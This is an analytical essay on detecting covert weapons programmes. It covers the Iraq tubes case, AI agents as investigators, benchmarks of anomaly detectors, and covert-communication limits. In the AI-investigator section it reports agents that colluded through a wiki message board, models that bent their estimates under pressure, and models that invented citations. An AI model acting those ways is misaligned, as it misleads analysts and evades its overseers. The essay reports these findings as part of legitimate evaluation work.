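Iraq declared that it had made 640 grams of uranium enriched to an average of 7.2% at one site and 685 grams enriched to 3% at Tarmiya. Together they contained about 67 grams of uranium-235, while the IAEA's planning figure for one bomb is 25 kilograms. Iraq was still far from a bomb by this route, but it had built much more than outsiders realised. In November 1990, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon before the late 1990s, partly because they had not detected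 a coordinated programme.

IAEA inspectors began a new campaign in May 1991 with much broader powers. Iraq's revised declaration still left out Tarmiya and three other secret sites. Iraqi authorities refused one team access to some places in June, but inspectors eventually found the equipment, including huge magnet poles pictured in the IAEA Bulletin (1992).

The earlier inspections checked only declared uranium. They would have produced the same result whether or not Tarmiya existed, so a clean report had a likelihood ratio of 1 for the question of hidden plants and should not have reassured anyone about them.

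### The aluminium tubes

American analysts remembered this failure when they learned in March 2001 that Iraq was trying to buy tens of thousands of strong aluminium tubes. The United States obtained samples from a shipment seized on its way to Iraq. The CIA thought the tubes were for gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed. The Department of Energy, where the government's main nuclear experts worked, thought they were for ordinary 81-millimetre artillery rockets.

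| Trace | CIA's interpretation | Contrary evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strong alloy | Suited to centrifuges | At least 14 countries used it in rockets, and Iraq had declared such a use in 1996 |
| Dimensions | Similar to old centrifuge designs | The same as Iraq's existing rocket tubes |
| Strict manufacturing limits | Excessive for rockets | Looser than centrifuges normally need |
| Price of up to $17.50 each | Showed a high priority | An American firm quoted $19.27 for tubes with looser limits |
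| Very large order | A huge enrichment plant | Enough for at least 100,000 centrifuges, more than any secret programme had run |

The Defense Intelligence Agency sided with the CIA. So did the Army's experts on conventional weapons, who thought the tubes were very unlikely to be for rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau and the IAEA agreed with the Energy Department.

Iraq's other purchases also offered a way to test the two explanations. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Evidence on Iraq's Aluminum Tubes Misrepresented* notes that an enrichment plant of that size would have needed hundreds of thousands of other specific parts, and that nobody had evidence of Iraq trying to buy them. According to Musings on Iraq (2018), a history blog, the Energy Department also pointed out that Iraq had bought the tubes openly and haggled over the price, which seemed odd for a secret programme.

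The strict manufacturing limits did need an explanation. According to Brookings' *Technical Difficulties*, engineers outside the CIA suggested that unskilled rocket engineers who lacked confidence in their own judgement might copy a foreign design as exactly as possible, and so demand better tubes than they needed.

The wrong explanation prevailed partly because all the agencies agreed that Iraq *could* use the tubes in centrifuges, but this did not make the centrifuge theory more likely than the rocket theory. The tubes matched the rockets exactly and would have made poor centrifuges, so their dimensions should have counted heavily in favour of rockets.

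The Army experts' support was also much weaker than it looked. Their two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's rockets, although the Energy Department had circulated them within the government in August 2001. The experts' agreement still made the CIA more confident. In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency refused because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

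Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, and the CIA treated this as a cover story. Iraq would have said this whether or not it was true, so the statement should have made almost no difference to the CIA's assessment. The CIA was wrong to count it as support for the centrifuge theory. If analysts treat every fact that contradicts their theory as deception, no evidence can change their minds.

In October 2002 most American intelligence agencies told the government that the tubes were compelling evidence that Iraq was reviving its nuclear programme. The Energy Department disagreed about the tubes but accepted the conclusion because of other weak evidence, including the reports about uranium from Africa. One of its analysts later conceded that the department had not wanted to deny the revival before the war, but said that nobody had applied political pressure.

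Better evidence was available before the invasion in March 2003. IAEA inspectors had returned to Iraq, and the Washington Post (2003) reported in January that the agency had found the tubes "not directly suitable" for enrichment and consistent with ordinary rockets. After the war, the Iraq Survey Group concluded that rockets were the best explanation and found no sign that Iraq had tried to revive its nuclear programme after 1991. The Institute for Science and International Security (2003) complained that the process had "permitted weak evidence to dominate strong evidence".

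The rocket theory also left some details unexplained. Shortly before the war, Iraq accepted lower-quality tubes made in Iraq, so it may not have needed such strict limits. The Survey Group attributed the strict limits mostly to bureaucratic inefficiency and engineers' fear of their superiors. An analyst who expected the right explanation to account for every detail might have rejected the rocket theory.

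### AI agents as investigators

An AI agent is a language model that can search websites and databases, read what it finds and decide what to look for next. It can do much of the slow work of checking an alarm. For the veterinary company, it could read a business registry in Chinese and a court judgment in German, look for the company's customers, and draft a list of possible explanations for the alarm, with a way to test each one.

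Using AI agents to check alarms could save a lot of time. According to *KYBench* (Ahn, Eber and Jagarlamudi, 2026), a software company's test of AI agents, a compliance analyst spends 30 to 90 minutes reviewing one business. At that rate, one person would need roughly three to nine years to check 10,000 alarms, whereas several agents could work on them at once.

Agents can also follow chains of ownership. A company may belong to a second company in another country, whose director also runs a third. Longer chains are less reliable because any link might be wrong, for example if the agent has confused two directors with the same name. If each link has a 95% chance of being right and the errors are independent, a chain of five links has only a 77% chance of being entirely right.

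An AI agent could have compared the tubes with Iraq's rockets in minutes, but only if it had the relevant records. The Army's analysts said that they had neither received the Energy Department's reports nor had access to the IAEA's information, and an agent working from the same files would have lacked the same information. Kathleen Vogel, writing for Centrum Balticum, says that AI is poor at inferring intent and cannot evaluate tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing the work. Past biological weapons programmes depended heavily on such knowledge.

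Agencies may also hesitate to send secret records to a company's servers. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of research, describes a test of GPT4all, which an organisation can run on its own computers. GPT4all achieved an F1 score of 0.90 at sorting open-source material, nearly as good as a commercial model.

### How AI investigators perform in tests

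AI models are already good at suggesting explanations. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) took 988 cases from documents such as scientific papers, accident reports and financial analyses, and used AI to remove the conclusions. Fifteen models read the remaining facts, then proposed explanations and ways to test them. Another AI model compared the answers in pairs, and its ranking was almost the same as that of human experts when both judged 1,500 comparisons.

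Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) ranked above the explanations taken from the original documents. In accident investigation, probably the closest of the six fields to weapons monitoring, only Sonnet 4.6 did. An AI model had extracted the original explanations, so ranking above them is not quite the same as outperforming the experts. The judges also rated how well the answers used the evidence and how useful they were, so a false explanation could score well.

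Zhong and colleagues also let the models choose from 12 techniques adapted from a handbook for intelligence analysts, including analysis of competing hypotheses. This raised one model's rating by 88 points and lowered another's by nearly 60, which are substantial changes given that the best and worst models were more than 360 points apart. One problem was that a model could discard too many of its explanations. An office should therefore test whether a technique helps its own model before requiring it.

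Models seem to be worse at judging their evidence than at arguing from it. The University of New Hampshire's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026) summarises a study in which John Borek and Seth Marcotte rated Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot against American intelligence standards. The models did best at considering alternatives, explaining why something mattered and arguing clearly, but struggled to describe the quality of their sources, express uncertainty and separate facts from assumptions. Their reports could therefore be very persuasive even when they are wrong.

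Some systems have also invented or misread evidence. The Decoder describes a test of AI research agents on 100 complex tasks. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research, scored 51 out of 100. OpenAI's o3 Deep Research stood out for accuracy, but about a third of its citations were wrong. NewsMeter's *OSINT Pulse* (2025) reports that seven AI systems, asked to identify the place, date and source of news photographs, got only 14 of 280 answers completely right. These systems are old and newer ones probably do better, but a reviewer still needs to check for the same kinds of mistake, such as giving an answer when a search has found nothing. The Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT's core assumptions. Here's how journalists should adapt* describes Gemini doing this when a journalist asked it to trace a fake video.

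*How good are slop-vestigators?* ran a more realistic test, giving agents the evidence from a real investigation into a group of OpenAI agents that had colluded through a message board on a wiki. The best models recovered up to 51% of the original findings, and they did better with more time. An agent that missed half the findings in a weapons case might miss the one that would clear the company.

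The wording of a request can also change the answer. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, gave 14 models invented data on hospital prices, in which mergers had raised prices by a known amount. They asked every model to "determine the effect", and in separate runs told the same model that they wanted to show that prices had risen, or that they had not. They measured how far a model gave way to the last request as

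(neutral estimate − pressured estimate) / neutral estimate

If a model estimated a rise of 4% when asked neutrally and 1% under pressure, it would score 0.75. The models that were most accurate when asked neutrally tended to change their estimates most under pressure. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all cut their estimates sharply. This is a reason not to choose a model as an investigator by accuracy alone. A score near zero doesn't make a model good either, since it could give the same wrong answer every time.

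In *Evaluating the Reliability of LLMs in OSINT Investigations*, Baloyi, Siphambili and colleagues found a similar weakness in a 2026 test of eight models, some of them old. They invented a group called the CtrlZ Society and gave the models its supposed social media posts, website registration and other traces. The models disagreed when told that several analysts considered the group extremist, but some complied when asked to write a summary saying that it was a credible and imminent threat. The researchers say that most models refused this request, but their results table marks five of the eight as complying.

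Many of the models' answers also gave Iceland as a possible location for the group, because the group had registered its website through a company there. The answers did not mention that this might be wrong until the researchers asked about possible mistakes. The test used one invented case with simple ratings, so it cannot show how often such errors occur.

An analyst should ask an AI agent for the most likely explanation of a purchase, rather than ask it to show that the purchase served a weapons programme. It may also help to withhold the alarm score until the agent has answered, because the agent could infer from a high score what the analyst expects to find.

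### Whether human review corrects the machine

According to Ujasusi's blog article *CIA's First Fully AI-Written Intelligence Report*, the CIA plans in the near term to have AI draft key judgements and check drafts against the agency's standards, with human analysts giving final approval. Annett, Giordano and Melley (2026) likewise argue in *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention* that AI cannot replace human judgement about whether a state has broken the treaty.

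Human approval will not help much if reviewers simply trust the machine. Pfaff (2026), a researcher at the US National Intelligence University, warns in the opinion article *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* that AI assessments sound authoritative and that a busy analyst may accept them uncritically. She cites Parasuraman and Manzey, who concluded in a 2010 review of experiments on automation that both experts and beginners rely too much on imperfect automated advice, and that training and instructions do not reliably prevent this.

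Baloyi and colleagues cite more recent experiments by Vicente and Matute (2023). Volunteers classified images for an invented medical condition, some of them with help from an AI system that made a systematic error. Those who had help tended to copy the error and kept making it after the help stopped. Intelligence analysts may be more sceptical than these volunteers, but the example of the Army's rocket experts shows that specialists can also strengthen a mistaken judgement without checking the underlying data.

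Checking every cited record would use up much of the time that AI saves. If a report cites 20 records and each takes two minutes to open and read, a full check takes 40 minutes, about as long as some human reviews take from scratch. A reviewer could instead open only the three or four records that would change the conclusion if they were wrong, which would take less than ten minutes. This works only if the report makes clear which records those are.

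Besides the score and summary, reviewers should therefore see the original shipping document, the features that raised the score, and the strongest evidence against each explanation. They also need a list of searches that found nothing, because an agent that searched the wrong registry may report that a company has no customers. When experts disagree, reviewers need to know what each expert had seen.

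Pfaff also recommends marking which parts AI wrote, recording the instructions it received, and keeping logs so that investigators can trace mistakes. Reviewers would probably benefit from writing down their own view of the records before reading the AI's conclusion. In the case of the tubes, the most useful page would have simply listed their measurements beside those of Iraq's rockets.

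## Testing a detector when known cases are few

An office that relies on a detector needs to know how many real cases it misses and how many innocent ones it flags. The natural test is to run it on past covert programmes, but few are known. Most of the well-documented ones ended decades ago, and governments still keep much of the evidence secret.

### The bias in known cases

Known programmes are the ones that somebody exposed, so they probably include too many careless ones. Suppose there have been 40 covert programmes, of which 20 were careless and bought equipment in their own names, and 20 were careful and used front companies. Investigators caught 16 of the careless programmes and two of the careful ones. Suppose also that a detector finds 95% of careless programmes and 10% of careful ones.

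| | Careless | Careful | Share the detector finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known programmes | 16 | 2 | 86% |
| Programmes still hidden | 4 | 18 | 25% |

An office that tested the detector on the 18 known programmes would conclude that it works well, even though the detector would miss three-quarters of the hidden ones. Training the detector on the known programmes could make this worse, because nearly all its examples would be of careless programmes.

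A known case is a fairer test of a detector if it was discovered by some means other than the data the detector searches. A defector exposed Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, so its purchases may not have been careless. It would therefore be a better test of a trade detector than a programme that customs officers caught because of its trade. But a handful of such cases is not enough to measure an error rate.

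### HAYSTAC

Researchers can get more cases by creating artificial ones. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, does this in its HAYSTAC programme (Hidden Activity Signal and Trajectory Anomaly Characterization). HAYSTAC deals with people's daily movements rather than weapons purchases, but it too has few known cases. IARPA's *Finding a Needle with HAYSTAC* (2022) identifies the lack of datasets with ground truth as the programme's main technical challenge.

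Teams first simulate the ordinary movements of a city's population. Some teams then insert particular activities, and others try to find them. For example, an inserting team might have four simulated people meet at a warehouse every week, fitting the meetings around their jobs and commutes. The organisers know which movements the team inserted, so they can count hits, misses and false alarms before the teams repeat the exercise.

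The programme began in 2023, and IARPA planned for it to last 44 months. The main contractors are Deloitte Consulting and Novateur Research Solutions. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, MITRE and Oak Ridge National Laboratory do the testing.

IARPA's programme summary, *HAYSTAC*, sets two goals. Detectors should find 80% of the anomalous activity, and the activity that teams generate to pass as normal should be only 10% detectable. Both goals require an accurate model of normal movement. A team that knows how people combine work, shopping and travel can use that knowledge to recognise unusual trips and to plan trips that look normal.

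Good generators also make it harder for a detector to score well by spotting flaws in the generated data. If inserted trips always began exactly on the hour, a detector could find them by their start times, but that method would be useless in a real city. *Geospatial Trajectory Generation via Efficient Abduction* (2024) describes one team's work on generating trips for the programme. The team's method represents a city as a network of locations and generates journeys between them by car and other means of transport.

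The two percentages are hard to interpret without a false alarm rate, and IARPA's public descriptions don't set a target for one. If a detector flags 10% of ordinary movement and 10% of generated movement, it cannot tell them apart. But if it flags 10% of generated movement and only 0.1% of ordinary movement, the generated movement is 100 times as likely to raise an alarm, so it is not well hidden.

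IARPA also argues that a detailed model of normal movement separates anomalous movement from movement that "maintains an expectation of privacy". If a commuter's journeys look like thousands of other people's, analysts have no reason to single that commuter out. Simulated populations also let researchers develop detectors without tracking real people.

Anyone who used a detector of unusual trips on a real city would have to collect everybody's movements, including the normal ones. Unusual trips may also be the ones people most want to keep private. In *Modeling Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty for Human Mobility and Anomaly Detection*, Wen, Cao and colleagues (2024) illustrate their detector with a simulated person who is usually at home from noon until early morning. The detector flagged this person for visiting a healthcare facility.

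### The NUMOSIM dataset

IARPA's descriptions of HAYSTAC include no trial results, but researchers at Novateur and the University of California, Los Angeles, have published a dataset that IARPA helped to fund (Stanford, He and colleagues, *NUMOSIM*, 2024). They trained a neural network on 180,000 samples from an American travel survey, then used it to generate eight weeks of activities for 200,000 imaginary residents of Los Angeles. They assigned each activity to a real place and used the road network and speed limits to calculate arrival times.

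The first four weeks contain only ordinary activity, so a detector can learn a baseline. The last four also contain inserted anomalies, some of them one-off and others repeated. In one example, a person who normally arrives at an elementary school at about 7.30 a.m. instead leaves home before 2 a.m., spends almost 11 hours at Silver Screen Sight and Sound, and reaches the school at 2 p.m.

*Back to Bayesics* (Duan, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) counts 381 anomalous people, or 0.19% of the population, and 3,468 anomalous stays at particular places, or about 0.02% of the 16.7 million stays.

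Researchers commonly score detectors on this dataset by *average precision*. They rank all the people from most to least suspicious and go down the list. Each time they reach an anomalous person, they note what share of the people so far are anomalous. Average precision is the mean of these shares:

AP = (1/*r*<sub>1</sub> + 2/*r*<sub>2</sub> + … + *n*/*r*<sub>n</sub>) / *n*

Here *n* is the number of anomalous people, and *r*<sub>1</sub>, *r*<sub>2</sub> and so on are their places in the ranking. If there are three and they rank 1st, 4th and 10th, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/4 + 3/10) / 3 = 0.6. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of anomalous people, which is 0.0019 in NUMOSIM.

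Another common measure is the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous person gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

### Results from 2024 to 2026

Stanford and colleagues first tried three neural networks that other researchers had designed for bus and taxi journeys. The networks' average precision for finding anomalous people was between 0.0016 and 0.0019, no better than guessing. A simple statistical test, which checked whether people had changed how often they visited each place, scored 0.016.

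Later detectors were built for people's daily routines. *BeSTAD* (Xie, Kim and colleagues, 2025) sorted trips into six types and looked for people whose mixture of types had changed. *TraXion* (Hsu, Shahabi and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to recognise altered visits and to compare each visit with those of other people at the same place. The table shows how well each method found anomalous people.

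| Study | Share of people anomalous | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford and colleagues, simple test | 0.19% | 0.65 | 0.016 |
| Wen and colleagues | 1.9% | 0.73 | 0.081 |
| Xie and colleagues | 0.19% | 0.78 | 0.010 |
| Hsu and colleagues | 0.19% | Not given | 0.576 |

Wen and colleagues used a version of NUMOSIM with only 20,000 people but all 381 anomalous ones, which made the test much easier. If a detector found half the anomalous people and flagged 1% of the others, about 49% of its alarms would be real in the smaller population, but only 9% in the full one. When Hsu and colleagues tested the same method, apparently with the original share of anomalies, its average precision was 0.021, compared with 0.081 in Wen and colleagues' test. Average precision depends on the share of real cases, so comparisons between datasets need to take that share into account.

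The 2026 result is a large improvement. At its best threshold, the model had an F1 score of 0.65. If its precision and recall were equal, it would have correctly flagged about 248 of the 381 anomalous people and wrongly flagged about 133 others.

But Hsu and colleagues had prepared the model with training exercises matched to the kind of anomaly in each dataset. Someone searching for a covert programme would not know which kind to prepare for. The researchers also tried the model without this preparation on real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, in which a team of authorised attackers had left 749 traces. The AUROC for individual logins was 0.86, but the average precision was only 0.017, and six other detectors did no better on that second measure. Finding intruders in a computer network is a different task, so the gap between 0.576 and 0.017 does not measure how much the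 preparation helped.

### Why a high score can come with few true alarms

The simple test by Stanford and colleagues had a similar gap between AUROC and average precision when they used it on individual stays. Its AUROC was high, at 0.906, but its average precision was 0.0165. That was about 80 times better than guessing, yet most of the stays ranked near the top would still have been ordinary.

The two measures differ because AUROC compares anomalous cases with ordinary ones in pairs, so it does not depend on how many ordinary cases there are. Suppose a detector ranks 2,000 of NUMOSIM's ordinary people as most suspicious, then all 381 anomalous people, then everybody else. Each anomalous person outranks 99% of the ordinary people, so the AUROC is 0.99. But an analyst who starts at the top will investigate 2,000 ordinary people before finding anyone anomalous. The average precision is about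 0.085, and when the analyst has found all 381, only 16% of the people investigated will have been anomalous.

Average precision is a better guide than AUROC to the top of a ranked list, so Xie and colleagues are wrong to conclude from their AUROC of 0.775 that their method consistently puts the most unusual behaviour there. Their average precision was 0.0096. They attribute this low figure mainly to their method detecting changes in behaviour that the dataset does not label as anomalies. That may be true, but an analyst looking for the labelled cases would still have to investigate and dismiss those changes.

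The same pattern appears in other simulations. In *CoBAD*, Wen, Cao and Akoglu (2025) looked for unexpected meetings and absences among 20,000 simulated people in Tokyo. On one dataset, their AUROC for individual events was 0.76, but the area under the precision-recall curve, which is nearly the same as average precision, was 0.017. They used simulated data because they knew of no large real dataset with both group behaviour and labelled anomalies.

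### Whether the planted cases are realistic

Azarijoo, Krumm and Shahabi (2026), in *IBAD*, object that NUMOSIM "does not capture genuine behavioral shifts" of the kind that matter in practice. Its anomalies change where people go and when, but a real change in someone's life may involve only familiar places. The 11-hour visit starting in the middle of the night supports their objection, since a person with something to hide would surely choose a less conspicuous time. The simple test's success also suggests that inserted visits are statistically obvious.

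Azarijoo and colleagues instead describe each day as a mixture of typical days, such as a working day, a day of leisure and a day at home. Their model predicts the mixture from a person's history and scores the difference from what happened:

score = Σ *p* log(*p* / *q*)

Here *p* is the observed share of each typical day, *q* is the predicted share, and the sum is over all types. Suppose the model predicts 70% work, 25% leisure and 5% home. A day with shares of 60%, 30% and 10% scores 0.03, while one with shares of 10%, 10% and 80% scores 1.93.

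The researchers tested the model by replacing one day in each person's record with a different day, either from the same person or from somebody else. They used data from NUMOSIM and from 70 people in Beijing in GeoLife, a collection of real movements that Microsoft researchers recorded between 2007 and 2012.

| Replacement day | Dataset | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| From another person | NUMOSIM | 0.89 | 0.147 |
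| From another person | GeoLife | 0.71 | 0.121 |
| From the same person | NUMOSIM | 0.79 | 0.055 |
| From the same person | GeoLife | 0.60 | 0.073 |

The AUROC was much lower on real data. Another detector, ICAD, came second in Hsu and colleagues' test on NUMOSIM's original anomalies, but its AUROC on GeoLife was between 0.48 and 0.57, about the same as guessing. Azarijoo and colleagues attribute this to the many gaps in GeoLife's records. Even if they are right, this is a serious weakness, because trade and payment records have gaps too.

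Their own test is not entirely realistic either. Each replacement day was one that somebody had lived (or, in NUMOSIM, a simulated ordinary day), but nobody was using it to hide anything. They also accepted a replacement only if its mixture of typical days differed enough from the original's. This favoured their detector, which looks for exactly that difference. Somebody planning a covert activity would try to keep the difference small.

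### How many test cases are enough

Even with perfectly realistic cases, a small test proves little. Suppose a detector finds all 30 of the cases that a team has planted. If its true miss rate is *m*, and the cases are independent, the probability of this result is

(1 − *m*)<sup>30</sup>

If a test uses 30 independent known cases, a detector with a 10% miss rate has about a 4% chance of catching them all. With a 5% miss rate, the chance is 21%, so a detector that misses one case in 20 could easily pass. At the usual 95% confidence level, catching all 30 shows only that the miss rate is below about 10%.

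As an approximation, *n* cases without an error show that the error rate is below 3/*n*. To show that a detector misses fewer than 1% of cases, a team would have to plant about 300 cases, and the detector would have to find them all.

Testing the false-alarm rate takes far more cases than testing the rate of missed cases, because the false-alarm rate has to be much lower. To show that it is below 1 in 100,000, a team needs about 300,000 innocent cases without a single alarm, or about 474,000 if there is one false alarm. A rate of 1 in 100,000 would still produce about ten false alarms in a search of a million firms.

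A detector that misses some cases also needs a large test. If it finds 24 of 30 known cases, its measured detection probability is 80%, the same as HAYSTAC's target, but the true figure could plausibly be from 61% to 92%. If it finds 305 of NUMOSIM's 381 anomalous people, the range narrows to about 76% to 84%.

Xie and colleagues used a random sample of 6,000 people from NUMOSIM that kept the original share of anomalies, so it contained only about 11 anomalous people. If the detector had ranked one of those 11 first, the average precision would have been at least 0.09, more than nine times what they reported. A test this small cannot reliably show which of two detectors is better.

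These calculations assume that the cases are independent. If 300,000 innocent shipments come from only 1,000 companies, and each company always trades in the same way, the test may provide little more information than 1,000 independent cases would. The results also apply only to cases like the ones in the test. If a detector finds all 300 clumsy purchases in a test, that result does not show how well it would detect careful ones.

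### Better tests

The most realistic approach is to plant cases in live data. An export licensing office could set up a small company and have it order a fermenter and a dryer from abroad through an intermediary. The order would pass through real shippers, customs clerks and data sellers, with their delays and spelling mistakes, so it would test the whole system and not just the software. The analysts should not know which companies are planted, or they might check those alarms more carefully than usual. Somebody has to keep a list of the planted companies, to protect the innocent suppliers and to remove the planted records before anyone trains a new model on them.

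Live cases are expensive, so an office might afford 30 but not 300. It can use those 30 to check whether a larger simulation is realistic. If the detector finds 90% of 1,000 simulated purchases but only 12 of the 30 live ones (40%), the simulated purchases are much too easy to detect.

An office should also test the detector on data from later years than the data it learned from. For example, it could train the detector on trade up to the end of 2023 and test it on 2024 and 2025. If it divided the shipments at random instead, the same company could appear in both sets, and the detector might recognise the company without having learned anything about covert buying. Testing on later data also shows how the detector performs when a pandemic, a new tariff or a war changes ordinary trade. NUMOSIM's test weeks follow its training weeks, but the same simulation produced both, so they are a weak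 test of how a detector would handle such changes.

*Recording-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal OT Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of attacks on industrial control systems, shows how to isolate the effect of changes in ordinary data on a detector's results. The researchers trained a detector on the earlier part of a recording of normal operation. They then kept the detector and the attacks the same and changed only the ordinary data they compared the attacks with. A trade office could do this by testing the same planted purchases against data from a quiet year and an unusual one.

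Another useful precaution is to save the detector's rankings and check them when a new covert buyer is exposed. If the rankings from two years earlier placed that buyer near the top, that is good evidence that the detector works, because nobody could have adjusted it with hindsight. This test is still biased towards buyers who get caught.

Finally, a separate team should choose the test cases and keep the answers. In Wen and colleagues' study, independent teams of experts at Novateur inserted the anomalies into two private datasets so that the developers would not design the detector around them. An outside laboratory would be even more independent. Xie and colleagues, by contrast, tuned the weights in their anomaly score for the best performance on NUMOSIM, the same dataset they used to report their results.

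The testers should also include kinds of activity the developers have never seen, as Project Hertha did with three types of money laundering. Each round needs new cases, because developers who have seen the answers can improve their score by tuning the detector to those cases, even if it gets no better at finding anything else.

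## When the hidden party knows it is watched

A detector that works well on past cases may do badly on future ones, because the people it looks for can change their behaviour. Arterburn and colleagues mention that illicit nuclear buyers switch suppliers and routes after law enforcement acts against them. They also cite an American commission that in 2005 blamed the weakening of traditional intelligence methods partly on adversaries' growing awareness of them. A watched party can respond in several ways, all of which have disadvantages for it.

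| Response | Effect on the watcher | Cost to the hidden party |
|---|---|---|
| Do less | Fewer traces to find | A smaller programme |
| Go slower | A weaker signal each month | Years of delay |
| Imitate the baseline | Covert work looks ordinary | Real staff and money spent on lawful work |
| Move to unwatched channels | The data contain nothing to find | Higher prices and less reliable goods |
| Restrict data | Larger gaps in the records | Harm to lawful trade and research |
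| Plant false traces | Wasted investigations | Evidence of deceit if somebody exposes them |

A detector that searches trade data can be useful without catching anybody, because a covert programme that slows down to avoid it gives its staff more time to defect. If there were a 5% chance each year that somebody inside revealed the programme, the chance of exposure would be 14% over three years and 54% over 15 years. Biopreparat had existed for about 15 years when Pasechnik defected.

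Hidden activity is harder to pass off as ordinary when outsiders check more closely. Davis estimates that civilian work made up only about 15% of Biopreparat's activity, but no outsider was comparing the institutes' purchases with their civilian output. A stricter check would have forced them to do more real civilian work. IARPA's HAYSTAC programme, which tries to generate movements that pass as normal, may give some idea of how difficult good imitation is.

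Restricting data works better for a government than for a company. Arterburn and colleagues expect governments to keep collecting accurate trade records, which they need for economic planning, but warn that governments may limit access to the records, remove details or publish them in formats that are hard to collect in bulk. The country at the other end of a shipment may still publish its own record. The sales documents for Iraq's growth medium came from abroad.

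### How much can hide in noise

Doing less and going slower work because ordinary activity varies. Suppose a country's lawful laboratories import an average of 100 tons of some material a month, with a standard deviation σ of 10 tons. A covert programme adds δ tons every month. After *n* months it has added *n*δ tons, while the random variation in the total has grown only to σ√*n*, because good and bad months partly cancel out. The ratio of the two measures how detectable the programme is:

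detectability = *n*δ / (σ√*n*) = δ√*n* / σ

If the programme adds 5 tons a month, its detectability reaches 5 × 6 / 10 = 3 after 36 months. A watcher who accepts a 1% false alarm rate would then have about a 75% chance of detecting it. If it adds 1 ton a month, it takes 900 months, or 75 years, to become equally detectable.

For a given detectability, the total the programme can hide therefore grows only as √*n*. At a detectability of 3, it can import 180 tons in three years but only twice that, 360 tons, in 12 years. A cautious programme that wanted to keep the chance of an alarm below 10% would have to stay at a detectability of about 1, which allows only 60 tons in three years.

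A better baseline also reduces the amount a party can hide. If an AI model cuts σ from 10 to 5, for example by accounting for school holidays and new vaccine factories, the watcher needs nine months instead of 36 to detect the extra 5 tons. This is probably the most useful thing AI can do against a careful opponent, since it doesn't require any examples of covert activity.

### The square root law

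Engineers have proved a similar limit for secret radio messages. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) considers a sender who wants to reach a receiver without a warden noticing that anybody is transmitting. The sender hides the signal in the random noise that every radio picks up.

Under the *square root law*, a sender can reliably hide a number of bits proportional to √*n* in *n* uses of the channel, and no more. If a sender can hide 100 bits in 10,000 uses, hiding 1,000 bits takes a million uses. A sender who keeps trying to exceed this limit will either almost certainly alert the warden watching the channel or send a message that the receiver cannot read reliably.

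The proof concerns the warden's two possible mistakes. Let α be the probability of a false alarm and β the probability of missing a real transmission. A warden who ignores the radio and guesses has α + β = 1. For a weak signal, Bash and colleagues show that even the best possible detector has

α + β ≥ 1 − (*P* / 2σ²) × √(*n* / 2)

where *P* is the average power of the signal and σ² is the power of the warden's noise. If the signal is 1% as strong as the noise, the two error probabilities add up to at least 0.96 after 100 observations, so the warden is barely better than guessing. After 10,000 observations the guarantee has fallen to 0.65. To keep it constant, the sender has to reduce *P* in proportion to 1/√*n*, so the total power over all *n* uses grows only as √*n*.

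The law is about bits and signal power, so it applies to imports only by analogy, although the statistics are much the same. A sender who does not know the minimum noise in the warden's receiver has to stay further below the limit. Similarly, a covert buyer who does not know how good the watcher's data are has to be more cautious.

*Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues, 2026) extends the law to a warden who first subtracts all the public transmissions he can track. The amount the sender can hide then depends on the noise left after subtraction. If errors in the subtraction add as much noise power as the warden's receiver does, the sender can hide twice as much as if the subtraction were perfect. When the leftover noise varies over time, the sender does best to concentrate the signal in the noisiest periods. A trade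 analyst should therefore not dismiss an odd figure just because it comes from a chaotic month.

### When the baseline is uncertain

The square root law assumes that the warden knows exactly how the noise behaves, but analysts of trade or scientific data almost never know their baseline that well.

Suppose the watcher knows only that lawful imports average between 95 and 105 tons a month. If the true average is 100, a programme can add 5 tons a month and the average will still look innocent, however many months the watcher observes. The hidden total now grows in proportion to *n*. In 30 years the programme could import 1,800 tons, compared with about 570 at a detectability of 3 if the watcher knew the baseline exactly. *Hiding Information in Noise* (Bash, Goeckel and colleagues, 2015) explains the equivalent result for radio by the warden's lack of "a constant baseline of noise for comparison".

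But the programme's managers may not know the true average either. If it is 103, their 5 tons will bring it to 108 and eventually expose them. *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty* (He, Yan and colleagues, 2016) criticised earlier work on radio for ignoring this risk by assuming that the noise was always at the level least favourable to the warden.

Suppose the noise may lie anywhere from 79% to 126% of its usual power. By the earlier method, a signal with up to 46% of the usual noise power would be safe. He and colleagues instead average over the possible noise levels, and their formula allows only 3.7% if the warden's two error probabilities must add up to at least 0.9. The sender can transmit at that power indefinitely, so uncertainty about the noise still breaks the square root law, but it helps the sender much less than people had thought.

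The watcher can also reduce the uncertainty by measuring the background noise when nobody is transmitting, as *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) points out. The sender gains a lasting advantage only if that noise keeps changing. Weapons analysts may have no such quiet period. Biopreparat, for example, was already part of Soviet biology in the late 1970s, so no Soviet data from those years would have shown them what Soviet biology looked like without it.

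Regular retraining can make hidden activity harder to detect. If a detector's baseline is the average of the past 12 months, it will treat steady covert purchases as normal within a year. Keeping an older baseline for comparison would help, but lawful industry also changes, so the older baseline will produce more false alarms over time.

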